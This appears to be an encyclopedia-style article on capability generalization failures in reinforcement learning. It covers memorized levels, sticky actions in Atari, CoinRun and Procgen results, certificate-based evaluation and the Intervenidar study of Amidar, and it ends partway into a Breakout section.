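# Capability Generalization Failures in Reinforcement Learning

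## What it means for a trained agent to lose its competence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Such agents play video games, balance poles and control simulated robots, and many do very well in the setting where they trained. In a slightly different setting, the same agent may stand still, push against a wall, repeat one useless action or move almost at random. Researchers call this a capability generalization failure, meaning that the agent loses its competence in the new situation and pursues no goal effectively. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this failure, in which an agent "fails to do anything sensible at test time", from goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent but pursues the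 wrong goal.

In the video game Amidar, the player moves along the lines of a board, earns reward for each line segment it crosses for the first time, and loses if it touches any of five enemies. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on their own copy of the game and then filled in a single segment before play began. The agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the change, if anything, put it nearer to finishing the board. When they filled in up to four segments, or started the player in an unfamiliar place, the agent mostly stayed where it was and often lost without crossing a segment.

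Trained agents can still collapse when their visual input changes. *VIGOR* (2026) tests a method for handling such changes on Robosuite, a set of simulated robot tasks. Most of the rival methods dropped to near-zero scores under severe changes.

### How reinforcement learning works

An episode, such as one play of a game, is divided into time steps. At each step the environment has a state, which is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the positions of the player and the enemies. The agent receives an observation of all or part of the state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward.

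The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode, often with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Training changes the policy so that the average return goes up. It puts no other pressure on the agent, so a situation that never arises in training has no direct influence on what the agent learns.

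Most methods also learn value estimates, which predict the return still to come. An action value, written Q(s, a), predicts the return after taking action a in state s. Some agents, such as the Amidar agent, have no separate policy and pick the action with the highest Q. Others have an actor, which alone chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training.

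### Levels, zero-shot tests and the generalization gap

A level is one instance of an environment, such as one maze or one game stage. To reason about many levels at once, researchers use the contextual Markov decision process (contextual MDP). An ordinary MDP consists of states, actions, a reward function, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action) and a distribution of starting states. A contextual MDP adds a context that stays fixed within an episode and differs between episodes. As formulated in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the context determines everything about a level except which actions are available.

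A designer trains the agent on one set of contexts and tests it on another. In a zero-shot test, the agent gets no further training in the new contexts. In Procgen, a common benchmark suite of arcade games, the agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels and is then tested on levels sampled from all those the game's generator can produce.

The generalization gap is the difference between average return on training levels and on unseen test levels. For a policy π,

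$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

where R(π, C) is the expected return of π over the contexts in the set C. An agent that averages 9 points on its training levels and 3 on new ones has a gap of 6. The number needs care. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random in both places has a gap of about zero, and that the size of the gap may mean little when rewards on the two sets are not comparable. They recommend reading it beside the test return and never in its place.

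A large gap also doesn't show how the agent behaved. An agent that freezes in a corner can lose the same reward as one that moves confidently to the wrong place. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) similarly criticizes the usual practice of running an agent in many unseen environments and counting successes, because the count does not identify the states and actions that caused a failure.

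Test levels may be new samples from the same distribution as the training levels. In Procgen, for example, a single generator makes all the levels, and the agent trains on only a few of them. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme, et al., 2021) shows that even in this setting, the policy that is best on the training contexts can be a poor choice for new ones. An out-of-distribution test is harder because its levels come from a different distribution, as when a robot trains in simulation and then works in a real warehouse. Between these two cases are tests that combine familiar factors in new ways. For example, an agent that has handled light objects on slippery floors and heavy objects on rough ones might meet a heavy object on a slippery floor.

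Several parts of the situation can shift.

| What changes | Part of the decision process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Observation function | New colors, or a camera at another angle |
| Layout | Starting state, which includes the map | Walls of a maze in new places |
| Starting position | Starting state | A player placed elsewhere on the board |
| Physics | Transition function | A heavier pendulum, more friction |
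| Other players | Transition function, if they count as part of the environment | Enemies that move by a new rule |

The reward can change too, but the agent then usually needs some signal of the new goal, because otherwise no single policy could do well. Research has covered these shifts unevenly. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the state, 29 the observations, and only 19 the dynamics, probably because rearranging or repainting a simulated world is easier than building one with adjustable physics.

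Witty and colleagues instead classify states by their relation to the agent's own behavior. On-policy states are those the trained agent visits when it follows its policy. Off-policy states are those it could reach by acting otherwise. Unreachable states are valid states that no sequence of actions from the training start can produce, such as the Amidar board with one segment already filled in. An agent may have visited many off-policy states while exploring, so it can perform well in them from memory, which is impossible in unreachable states.

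### A worked example on a five-by-five grid

The simplest version of the failure needs no neural network and can occur on a grid of five columns and five rows. The agent starts in the bottom left cell and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top right cell, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after 20 steps. The agent keeps a table of 100 values, one for each pair of cell and action, all starting at zero.

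Suppose the designer trains this agent by repeatedly replaying one recorded route, which goes four steps right along the bottom row and then four steps up the right-hand column. After each move, the learning rule sets the entry for that move to the reward plus γ times the largest entry in the next cell. With γ = 0.9, the entry for the final move settles at 1, the one before it at 0.9, and so on back to the first move, which settles at 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The other 92 entries stay at zero.

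In play, the agent picks the action with the largest entry and breaks ties in a fixed order (up, right, down, left). From the usual start, it follows the route without a mistake. If it instead starts in the second column, third row, all four entries for that cell are zero, so it goes up. The next cell's entries are also all zero, so it goes up again and reaches the top row. The wall then keeps it in the same cell, so it keeps choosing up and pushes against the wall for the remaining 18 steps.

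The same happens from all 16 cells off the route, including the cell immediately left of the goal, where one step right would have reached the goal. If the test starts the agent once in each of the 24 cells other than the goal, the agent succeeds from eight, for an average undiscounted return of one third. The training return was 1, so the generalization gap is two thirds.

The agent pushes upward because of the tie-breaking order, not because of anything it learned. If "right" or "down" comes first in that order, the same table succeeds from all 24 cells, because either move eventually carries the agent onto the route. If "left" comes first, the agent gets stuck against the other wall. With random tie-breaking, it would wander until it reached the route by chance or ran out of time. Off the route, then, whether the agent looks competent, stuck or aimless depends on an arbitrary programming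 choice. Witty and colleagues, who illustrate their categories with their own small gridworld, remark that nobody should expect an agent with this kind of table to generalize.

### What a neural network changes

Most interesting problems have far too many states for a table, so designers use a neural network as a function approximator, a formula with adjustable weights that maps any observation to values or action probabilities. All states share the same weights, so learning in one state changes the output in others, which makes generalization possible. Unlike a table with blank entries, the network produces an output for every observation, including those far from the training data, where nothing in training constrains the output.

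*Exactness at Inference* (2026) illustrates this with small networks fitted to the curve x² between −3 and 3. The networks use ReLU units, so their output is made of straight segments. More data inside the interval improves the placement of the segments, but outside it the last segment continues indefinitely. A line that leaves x = 3 with a slope of 6 reaches 51 at x = 10, where the true value is 100, and the output includes no indication that this value is a guess.

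*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training distribution, predictions often drift toward a constant instead of extrapolating linearly. This constant is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. A policy that behaved this way would give nearly the same action probabilities whatever the observation. Depending on those probabilities, the agent would appear to repeat itself or act at random.

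Errors in value estimates can also reduce competence, because an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to favor actions it overestimates. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes this problem in agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. The learning rule takes the largest value over all actions, including actions absent from the data, and passes the inflated estimate back to the states that lead there. The Amidar agent had a related weakness, although it trained by playing. Its value errors were small and centered on zero in the normal game, but it always overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states, and the larger the overestimate, the less reward it collected.

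### Work before deep reinforcement learning

Researchers found that value estimates could be unstable long before they used large networks. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (1995), Boyan and Moore studied value iteration, which repeatedly recomputes the estimated cost of reaching the goal from each state using the estimates for neighboring states. Value iteration converges when the estimates are stored in a lookup table, so they replaced the table with function approximators and tried some very easy problems. One was a square in which each short step costs 0.5 and the goal lies in the top right corner, so the true cost forms a sloping plane.

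A quadratic function can represent a plane exactly, but it still failed because the intermediate estimates are flat in the middle and bend down near the goal. The fitted quadratic put the cost too low in the corner farthest from the goal. The next round of updates used that low value, which lowered the estimates around the corner and enlarged the error. The final policy led away from the goal. A neural network did reach the right policy on this square, a result the paper classifies as lucky, but it diverged when high-penalty puddles were added, and again on a task in which a weak car must back up one hill to climb another. The paper's remedy, Grow-Support, works outward from the goal and accepts a state's estimate only after a simulated run has confirmed it.

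A year later, Sutton replied in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reporting good results on all three of those tasks and on a harder one, in which a two-link robot swings itself up. His approximator laid several overlapping grids of tiles over the state space, so that each update changed the estimates only nearby. His agents also learned from the states they actually passed through, whereas Boyan and Moore had updated a fixed set of states offline. In his experiments, learning only from the outcomes of complete runs, which was close to Boyan and Moore's remedy, did substantially worse. The exchange showed that function approximation could work and that its success depended on details, but both sides studied learning within a single task and did not test their agents on a changed one.

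*Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2000 conference paper by Morimoto and Doya that they later expanded for a journal, changed the task after training. It used an idea from control theory: while the controller tries to earn reward, a second player, the disturber, pushes the system in the most harmful way. A penalty on large pushes keeps the disturber from pushing without limit. Morimoto and Doya trained a controller this way, along with a standard one, to swing up a 1-kilogram pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01. Both learned the task, and the standard controller needed fewer swings. When the mass was raised to 3 kilograms and the friction coefficient to 0.3, the standard controller could no longer swing the pendulum up, but the robust one still could.

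*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) describes how researchers can overfit an algorithm to a benchmark. A designer with a simulator can keep adjusting the settings until the algorithm excels on one benchmark, and the score then reflects the designer's knowledge of that benchmark as much as the algorithm's ability to learn. At the extreme, an algorithm that already contains the best policy for the car-and-hill task beats every algorithm that has to learn it. The paper proposes scoring algorithms on many environments sampled from a distribution, and tries this with a learner that estimates the range of observations itself. Over 100 test environments, it roughly matched a rival that was given the correct ranges in advance. A single familiar benchmark would have hidden the benefit of estimating them.

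They warned about overfitted algorithms but were less concerned about a learned policy overfitting its training data, since a simulator can always supply fresh data for testing. That reassurance did not hold for deep networks. Kirk and colleagues cite several studies from 2018 onward in which policies did badly on slightly altered levels and often failed when only the random seed changed.

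## Memorized levels and action sequences

The policies that failed when only the random seed changed resembled the agent on the five-by-five grid, whose table held good moves for one route and zeros everywhere else. On a much larger scale, a neural network can also learn a good response to each situation in its training levels, and so earn a perfect training return, without learning a rule that carries over to other levels.

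Suppose a platform game generates each level from a number, the seed, which determines the platforms, enemies and background. An agent trained on 100 seeds plays each level thousands of times. Whenever an episode ends in reward, the learning rule raises the probability of the actions the agent took, given the frames in which it took them. The network can learn to jump when a saw is just ahead, or when it sees a cloud that happens to hang above that saw in level 37. Both associations earn the same reward, so once the agent collects the maximum on all 100 levels, nothing in training favors the saw over the cloud. An agent that relies on the cloud can then fail on a new level, where there are still saws but the clouds are in different places.

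### Action sequences in Atari games

An agent can go further and ignore the screen altogether. The Arcade Learning Environment lets researchers train agents on dozens of Atari 2600 games. The original console had no source of randomness, so each game starts in the same state and the same series of joystick moves always has the same result. An agent can therefore search for one good series and replay it. Such a policy is called open-loop because it does not react to what the agent observes, as a closed-loop policy does.

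*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) used an algorithm called the Brute to demonstrate the problem. The Brute keeps a tree of the action histories it has tried and the score each one earned. Because the game is deterministic, one try is enough to measure a history's score exactly. The algorithm follows the best path found so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. After 50 million frames it beat the Deep Q-Network (DQN), the best-known neural network agent for Atari, in two of five games, though it hardly scored at all in Freeway. An earlier study, using a different protocol, had found that the Brute beat the best learning method in 45 of 55 games.

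Their answer was sticky actions. At each step, the environment ignores the agent's choice with probability ς and repeats the previous action:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

Here a_t is the action the agent chose and A_t the one the game executes. With ς = 0.25, a memorized sequence soon falls out of step with the game. The Brute's scores collapsed, and DQN's barely moved:

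| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |

Researchers had tried other kinds of noise. Some began each game with a random number of idle steps, but the game stays deterministic after that, and methods like the Brute still score well. Others replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, which can do serious harm in a game like Q\*bert, where a single wrong jump costs a life. With sticky actions, the agent can still choose a different action on the next step. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for training agents, turned sticky actions on by default. In its experiments, they usually lowered scores but did not change the ranking of the two agents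 tested.

### Mazes with random rewards

DQN's steady scores under sticky actions are weaker evidence that it had learned to play than they seem, because an agent can memorize a level without memorizing a sequence of actions. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using grid mazes where the agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids objects with negative ones. The best possible return was always 2.1. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on held-out mazes.

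The agents reached the best possible training return in every case. On the simplest type of maze, the top three agents averaged a return of −0.1 on new mazes after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1, a perfect score, after 10,000. An agent that moves at random also scores below zero, because it loses 1 point if it runs out of time.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the networks could memorize. They flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes with some probability and kept the result fixed for each maze. At a probability of one half, an object's appearance does not predict its value, so the agent can score only by remembering which objects are good in which maze. Agents trained on 1,000 such mazes still averaged a return of 2.0 on them, compared with −0.1 on the test mazes. With 10,000 mazes, the training return fell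 to 1.2, which suggests that the network was nearing the limit of what it could memorize.

Zhang and colleagues then tested agents trained without added noise on their training mazes, using sticky actions, random starting positions, or both. Agents that failed on new mazes still scored highly. A repeated move typically pushes the agent slightly off its path, and the network still produces sensible actions because it handles nearby positions similarly. Sticky actions therefore reveal memorized action sequences but can miss memorized levels. Adding the same noise during training raised test scores a little, but the agents still learned the random mazes almost perfectly. They concluded that researchers should hold out separate test levels even when the environment is noisy.

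An agent's capacity to memorize does not by itself determine how well it generalizes. The same study compared convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in the image, with fully connected networks, which treat each position separately. The convolutional design suits the ordinary mazes because an object there has the same value wherever it is. After training on 100 mazes, both types had perfect training returns, but on new mazes the convolutional agents averaged 1.2 and the fully connected agents 0.9. A larger convolutional network memorized random mazes at least as well as the fully connected one and still did better on new ordinary mazes.

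### Seeds, natural images and hand-made levels

The amount of training variety an agent needs depends on the task. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained agents on simulated control tasks with different numbers of random seeds, where each seed fixes a starting state or goal. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, agents did well on unseen seeds after training on about 10. In Thrower, where a robot arm throws a ball into a box, five were enough. When the scene had five boxes and the agent was given a label naming the right one, a gap between performance on training seeds and unseen seeds remained even with 100 training seeds.

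They also randomized the rewards by multiplying them, in some regions of the state space, by a random number fixed for each seed. Agents trained on one seed learned the random rewards, but agents trained on 100 seeds couldn't memorize them all and instead followed the true reward until no true signal was left.

Simulated tasks contain little irrelevant detail, which may make agents seem to generalize better than they do, so the same study also used tasks built from real images, such as handwritten digits. The agent starts in the middle of a covered image, moves a small window to uncover parts of it, and earns a reward for naming what the image contains. Even after training on 10,000 images, agents did better on the training images than on test images. Ten seeds in a simulator and 10,000 images are hard to compare directly, but the contrast is a reason not to treat success in a simple simulator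 as proof of general skill.

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on simple versions of four arcade games. In their version of Zelda, the player must grab a key and leave through a door without getting killed. An agent trained on one human-designed level scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level, but between −0.58 and 0.07 on the other four human-designed levels. On three of those four, it did worse than random play. Training on four levels raised the score on the fifth to only 1.91.

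Justesen and colleagues then generated a new level for every training episode. In one version, each win made the next levels slightly harder and each loss made them easier. In Zelda, the agent trained this way scored 4.51 out of 6.87 on the hardest generated levels and between 0.88 and 3.74 on the human-designed ones. In Frogs, a copy of Frogger, it won 57 percent of the hardest generated levels and none of the five human-designed ones. One of those five starts the player in a row with a river, which the generator never produces. The other four resembled some of the generated levels, and Justesen and colleagues do not explain why the agent failed on all of them. In a third game, Solarfox, agents trained on hard generated levels did about as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones. Generating levels kept agents from memorizing single levels, but they could still overfit to the generator.

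### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a game built to measure the generalization gap. The player starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right. Saws, pacing enemies and chasms lie in between, and touching any of them is fatal. Only the coin gives reward. The level ends when the player gets the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. Each level is generated from a seed, so the designer can make as many as needed. The game is easy enough that an agent trained on plenty of levels learns to solve nearly all of them.

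They trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight had a fixed set of between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth met a freshly generated level in every episode, about 2 million in all. If the episodes are of similar length, an agent with 100 levels plays each of them about 20,000 times. The whole experiment ran five times with new training sets, first with a small network of three convolutional layers (Nature-CNN) and then with a deeper one (IMPALA-CNN). These are the average percentages of levels solved:

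| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The small network overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeably with 16,000. Earlier work on transfer between tasks had used far fewer levels. The small network's training score also fell from over 99 percent to about 89 as the set grew, apparently because it could no longer succeed by memorizing each level. The deeper network did better on new levels when trained on 500 or more, but with 100 training levels both networks had the same gap of about 33 points between training and test scores. Extra depth did not help there because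 so few levels did little to favor a general rule over memorization.

Agents overfit more in two further games than in CoinRun. In CoinRun-Platforms, the agent searches a larger level for several coins and must remember where it has been. After training on 100 levels, agents averaged a return of 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. In RandomMazes, the agent sees only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around it and must find the goal in a maze of up to 25 by 25 cells. The gap between performance on training levels and new levels was still sizeable at 20,000 training levels and disappeared only at around 128,000.

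### Remedies tested on CoinRun

Agents trained on a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels did worse on new levels, by a margin large enough to show whether a remedy worked. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues tested several remedies from supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that trains on labeled examples. L2 regularization adds a penalty for large weights. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Their version of data augmentation covered random rectangles of the screen with random colors. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside the network using statistics from the current batch of data. All four improved results on new levels, though dropout helped less than L2 regularization. Combining three of them worked only slightly better than the best one alone, which suggests that they all address the same weakness.

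The researchers also added randomness, either by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training or by rewarding the policy for keeping its choices varied. Both helped more than any of the borrowed methods, though the comparison isn't quite even, since the agents with added randomness trained for 512 million steps and those with L2 for 256 million. The result also seems to conflict with the maze study, in which noise did not prevent memorization. Both findings can be true if noise makes levels harder, but not impossible, to memorize. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues also saw test scores rise slightly with noise, but they judged it by a harder standard, whether it stopped agents from learning random rewards.

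Adding training levels narrowed the gap more than any of these methods did. With the deeper network and none of them, increasing the number of levels from 500 to 4,000 raised the test score from 80 to 96 percent.

### Procgen and where it stands

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) released Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games beginning with CoinRun, to test whether the pattern held across many games. They trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. The pattern held, and almost all agents overfitted strongly to the small sets. Closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games the training return also rose once the set was large enough, whereas in supervised learning training performance usually falls as the dataset grows. They attribute the rise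 to easy levels in the large sets, where the agent learns skills that help with harder ones. Larger networks again generalized better, and the small network from the CoinRun experiments almost completely failed to train.

In one of their experiments, agents played levels in a fixed sequence, roughly as in Atari training, instead of playing a randomly drawn level each episode. Every episode started from the first level, and the agent moved on only after a success. In most games, agents became competent on the first several levels. But when tested on levels in random order, they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

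To combine the 16 games into one score, Procgen rescales each game's return:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

R_max is roughly the best achievable return, and R_min is the return of an agent trained with its screen blacked out. In CoinRun, R_min is 5 out of 10, which means the blind agent reaches the coin in half of the levels. The 67 percent success rate that agents reached after training on 100 levels is less impressive by comparison, even though the Procgen version of the game is somewhat harder than the original.

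Researchers still use Procgen, but they test agents on different sets of levels, so scores from different papers can measure different things. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the usual protocol, in which the 200 training levels are among the possible test levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) excludes the training levels from the test. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) evaluates agents on the same 200 levels they trained on, so its scores measure learning rather than generalization.

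*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) is the most detailed recent check of what the scores mean. Keshari trained agents on eight of the games for 8 million steps, then on three games in a 25-million-step setup. The average normalized score on unseen levels was 0.19 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, both well below what longer training runs achieve. Keshari also reported the return of an agent that presses buttons at random on the same levels, which is a more useful comparison.

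In Heist, the player collects colored keys in a maze to unlock a gem, and each level gives a reward of either 10 or nothing. After 25 million steps, the agents averaged 6.94 on their training levels, solving about 69 percent of them. Random play scored 3.54 on those levels. On new levels the agents averaged 3.00, no better than random play at 3.15. Runs of 8 million steps had reached 4.42 on training levels and 2.88 on new ones, so the longer setup raised the training score but barely changed the score on new levels. It also changed how the agents collected data, so the extra steps may not be the only cause. Agents in the Procgen paper finished training at about 2 on new Heist levels, so the failure is not limited to Keshari's agents.

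The score also depends on whether the evaluator samples actions according to the policy's probabilities or always takes the most probable action. In Miner, a digging game, the same trained networks averaged 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 when always taking the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. Always taking the most probable action may leave the agent repeating a move that keeps failing, though Keshari did not isolate the cause. Of 11 published Procgen codebases that test on held-out levels, nine sample actions without an explicit choice at the point of evaluation.

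### What one distribution and one average leave out

In CoinRun and Procgen, the same generator makes both the training and the test levels, so neither benchmark tests how an agent copes with a situation the generator would never produce, such as the river in the starting row of Frogs or the altered Amidar boards on which an agent stopped moving. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition built on Procgen, which evaluated entries on four games that its organizers had created for the purpose. The new games made it harder to tune an algorithm to the public ones, the danger that Whiteson and colleagues had pointed out, but the competition tested learning algorithms on new games rather than trained agents on unfamiliar kinds of level.

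Average return and the generalization gap computed from it don't show how an agent failed. A CoinRun score of zero can mean that the agent died or that it spent 1,000 steps against a wall. Average return can also hide what a successful agent learned. The coin is always at the far right in both training and test levels, so an agent that learned to run right scores as well as one that learned to get the coin. Langosco and colleagues later distinguished the two by moving the coin.

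Justesen and colleagues watched replays of their Zelda agent and saw that it reliably killed and avoided enemies but only sometimes took the key and left through the door. They could not tell whether the mazes were too hard for the agent or whether it was not pursuing the key and door at all. A score of 4.51 out of 6.87 fits both explanations.

### Certificates in place of success counts

Two recent papers aim to improve on evaluating an agent by averaging its results over many levels. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trains a predictor that takes an agent's network weights and estimates how well the agent will generalize. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* evaluates each step of the agent's behavior using a learned function called a certificate.

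The certificate applies to families of tasks that change in a regular way. In one example, a car must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and in each successive task the start and the goal lie one unit further to the left. The certificate C(s, i) assigns a number to state s in task i, which works like a measure of the distance still to go. It must meet four conditions on a set of demonstration runs:

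1. It is zero or more in every safe state.
2. It falls by at least a fixed amount ε at each step until the car reaches the goal.
3. Its value at the end of one task is higher than at the start of the next.
4. It is negative in every unsafe state.

A run that meets these conditions must succeed. Suppose the value starts at 10 and ε is 0.5. The value can't fall below zero before the car reaches the goal, so the car must get there within 20 steps. The car also never enters an unsafe state, because the value never turns negative on the way.

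A neural network learns the certificate from successful and crashed runs that a planner generates for the first few tasks. The evaluator then runs each agent on later tasks and measures the share of states that violate a condition. The experiments used a simulated car, with 5 training tasks and 15 unseen ones, and two robot arms, with 4 training tasks and 6 unseen ones. In every experiment, agents with lower violation rates solved more unseen tasks, and standard algorithms did poorly. Some algorithms designed to generalize kept violation rates low when there was no obstacle, but they struggled when there was one, and some runs had violation rates above 90 percent.

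The evidence for the method is narrower than this agreement suggests. Every step after a collision counts as a violation, so a crash automatically raises the violation rate on tasks with obstacles. The proof covers only the demonstration runs, but the evaluator applies the network to tasks it wasn't trained on, so the certificate has to generalize too. The method also needs good demonstrations, which may be hard to get in complex environments.

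The certificate locates the step where an agent stopped making progress, but it does not identify the kind of failure. A car that stands still and a car that drives steadily to the wrong place both break the second condition at every step.

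## States the network does not recognize

To explain why an agent stopped making progress at a particular step, we have to look inside the network that turned the observation into an action. A small change to the board made the Amidar agent stand still. The network computes features from the screen and then value estimates from those features, so an error in the features can carry through to the action.

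Features are the numbers that the early layers of a Q-network compute from the screen. The last layer computes the value of each action as a weighted sum of them:

$$Q(s, a) = w_{a,1} h_1(s) + w_{a,2} h_2(s) + \dots$$

where h₁(s), h₂(s) and so on are the features of state s, and the weights w differ from action to action. Training adjusts features and weights until the sums match the returns that the agent collects, but it does so only for combinations of features that come up in training.

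Suppose a network has two features and two actions. In a familiar state, the features are 4 and 1. The action "up" has weights 2 and 0, so its value is 8, and "stay" has weights 1 and 3, so its value is 7. The agent moves up. If someone fills in one segment of the board, the second feature rises from 1 to 2. The value of "up" is still 8, but the value of "stay" rises to 10, so the agent stays. No training state had features of 4 and 2, so the agent never stayed in one, collected nothing and learned a lower value for staying. Because the player hasn't moved, the next screen looks almost the same and the agent stays again.

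The overestimate hurt the agent's performance here only because it raised one action's value relative to the other's. If the change had added 5 to both values, the agent would still have moved up.

### The rebuilt Amidar

Witty and colleagues wrote Intervenidar to look for this chain in a trained agent. It is a copy of Amidar that lets experimenters edit the game as well as its image. The board has 88 line segments, and the five enemies follow a fixed timetable. Experimenters can fill or add segments, move or remove enemies, and place the player anywhere. The agent was a DQN with three standard improvements. Its input was the last four frames in grayscale, and its training reward leveled off after about 50 million actions.

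Their division into on-policy, off-policy and unreachable states rests on a small probability α: a policy counts as reaching a state only if it gets there with probability above α. A screen of random pixels doesn't count as a state at all, so nobody should expect the agent to cope with one. An agent generalizes to a group of states if, for every state and action in the group,

$$|\hat{q}(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a)| < \delta \quad \text{and} \quad q^*(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a) < \beta$$

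where q̂ is the network's estimate, q_π is the return the agent really gets, q\* is the best possible return, and δ and β are small. The agent has to predict its own results and also play nearly as well as anyone could. Witty and colleagues call success on off-policy states interpolation and success on unreachable states extrapolation.

They produced off-policy states by handing the agent a game that a person or a differently trained agent had begun, or by forcing 10 or 20 random moves in the middle of its own game. For unreachable states, they altered the board before play in five ways. For each alteration, they also trained a fresh agent on boards altered in that way:

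| Change before play | Reward of an agent trained on such boards, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|
| One new vertical segment | 94% |
| Player starts in another place | 90% |
| One to four segments already filled in | 77% |
| One enemy moved up to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

The fresh agents serve as a control and show that the boards were playable. The original agent did worst on boards with filled segments and on boards with a new starting place, but agents that had practiced on such boards collected 77 and 90 percent of the baseline reward. The four filled segments are less than 5 percent of the total, so they can't account for a tenfold loss of reward. The 14 percent for boards with fewer enemies is odd, since fewer enemies should make the game easier for a person.

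### Value estimates and distance from the training data

Witty and colleagues measured the error in the value of a state as the network's estimate minus the return the agent went on to collect:

$$\text{VEE}(s) = \hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)$$

The agent collected least where this error was largest, but that correlation is weaker evidence for the chain than it looks, because the agent's own return is part of the formula. If a network predicts a return of 5 everywhere, and the agent collects 5 on the normal board and 1 on an altered one, the error rises from 0 to 4 even though the network's output is the same. The formula also measures error in the value of the whole state, while the choice of move depends on how the actions rank. The measurements do show that the estimates stayed too high on boards where the agent was about to lose, so they gave no warning of the loss.

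The evidence on features is more direct. Witty and colleagues measured how far the last layer's activity on altered boards was from its activity on training states. Boards with filled segments and new starting places were farthest away, and the agent did worst on them. They concluded that the agent does not "recognize" these boards. Five kinds of change are a small sample for a correlation, but the result is what the chain predicts. They add that a network could also fail by assigning nearly the same features to states that differ in ways that matter.

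### Fifty random moves

Two changes improved the agent without letting it practice on altered boards. Stopping training early helped slightly, and shrinking the network helped a little more, especially when the layers after the image filters had half as many units. In CoinRun, by contrast, the deeper network had done better on new levels.

Starting each training episode with 50 random moves, then playing as usual, helped the most. The agent trained this way beat the standard agent in every test. It collected almost twice as much reward as the standard agent when it took over games that people had started and on all the altered boards. On boards with a displaced enemy, it did almost as well as the agent that had trained on them.

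Fifty random legal moves can't produce an unreachable state, so the network didn't improve on the altered boards by memorizing them. The random moves may have helped because they scatter the player over the board, so the network has to fit correct values to a wider range of feature combinations. Much of the loss remains, however. Where reward had dropped to a tenth of its original level, doubling it only raises it to a fifth.

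Witty and colleagues also froze each agent's image filters and retrained the remaining layers for 25 million steps against enemies that moved by a new rule. The agents with random openings had no consistent advantage, so their better play on altered boards doesn't prove that their filters had learned more general features.

### Breakout with a changed picture

An agent could fail on an altered game because it doesn't recognize the state or because it has no useful response to it. One experiment with Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, distinguishes between these explanations.

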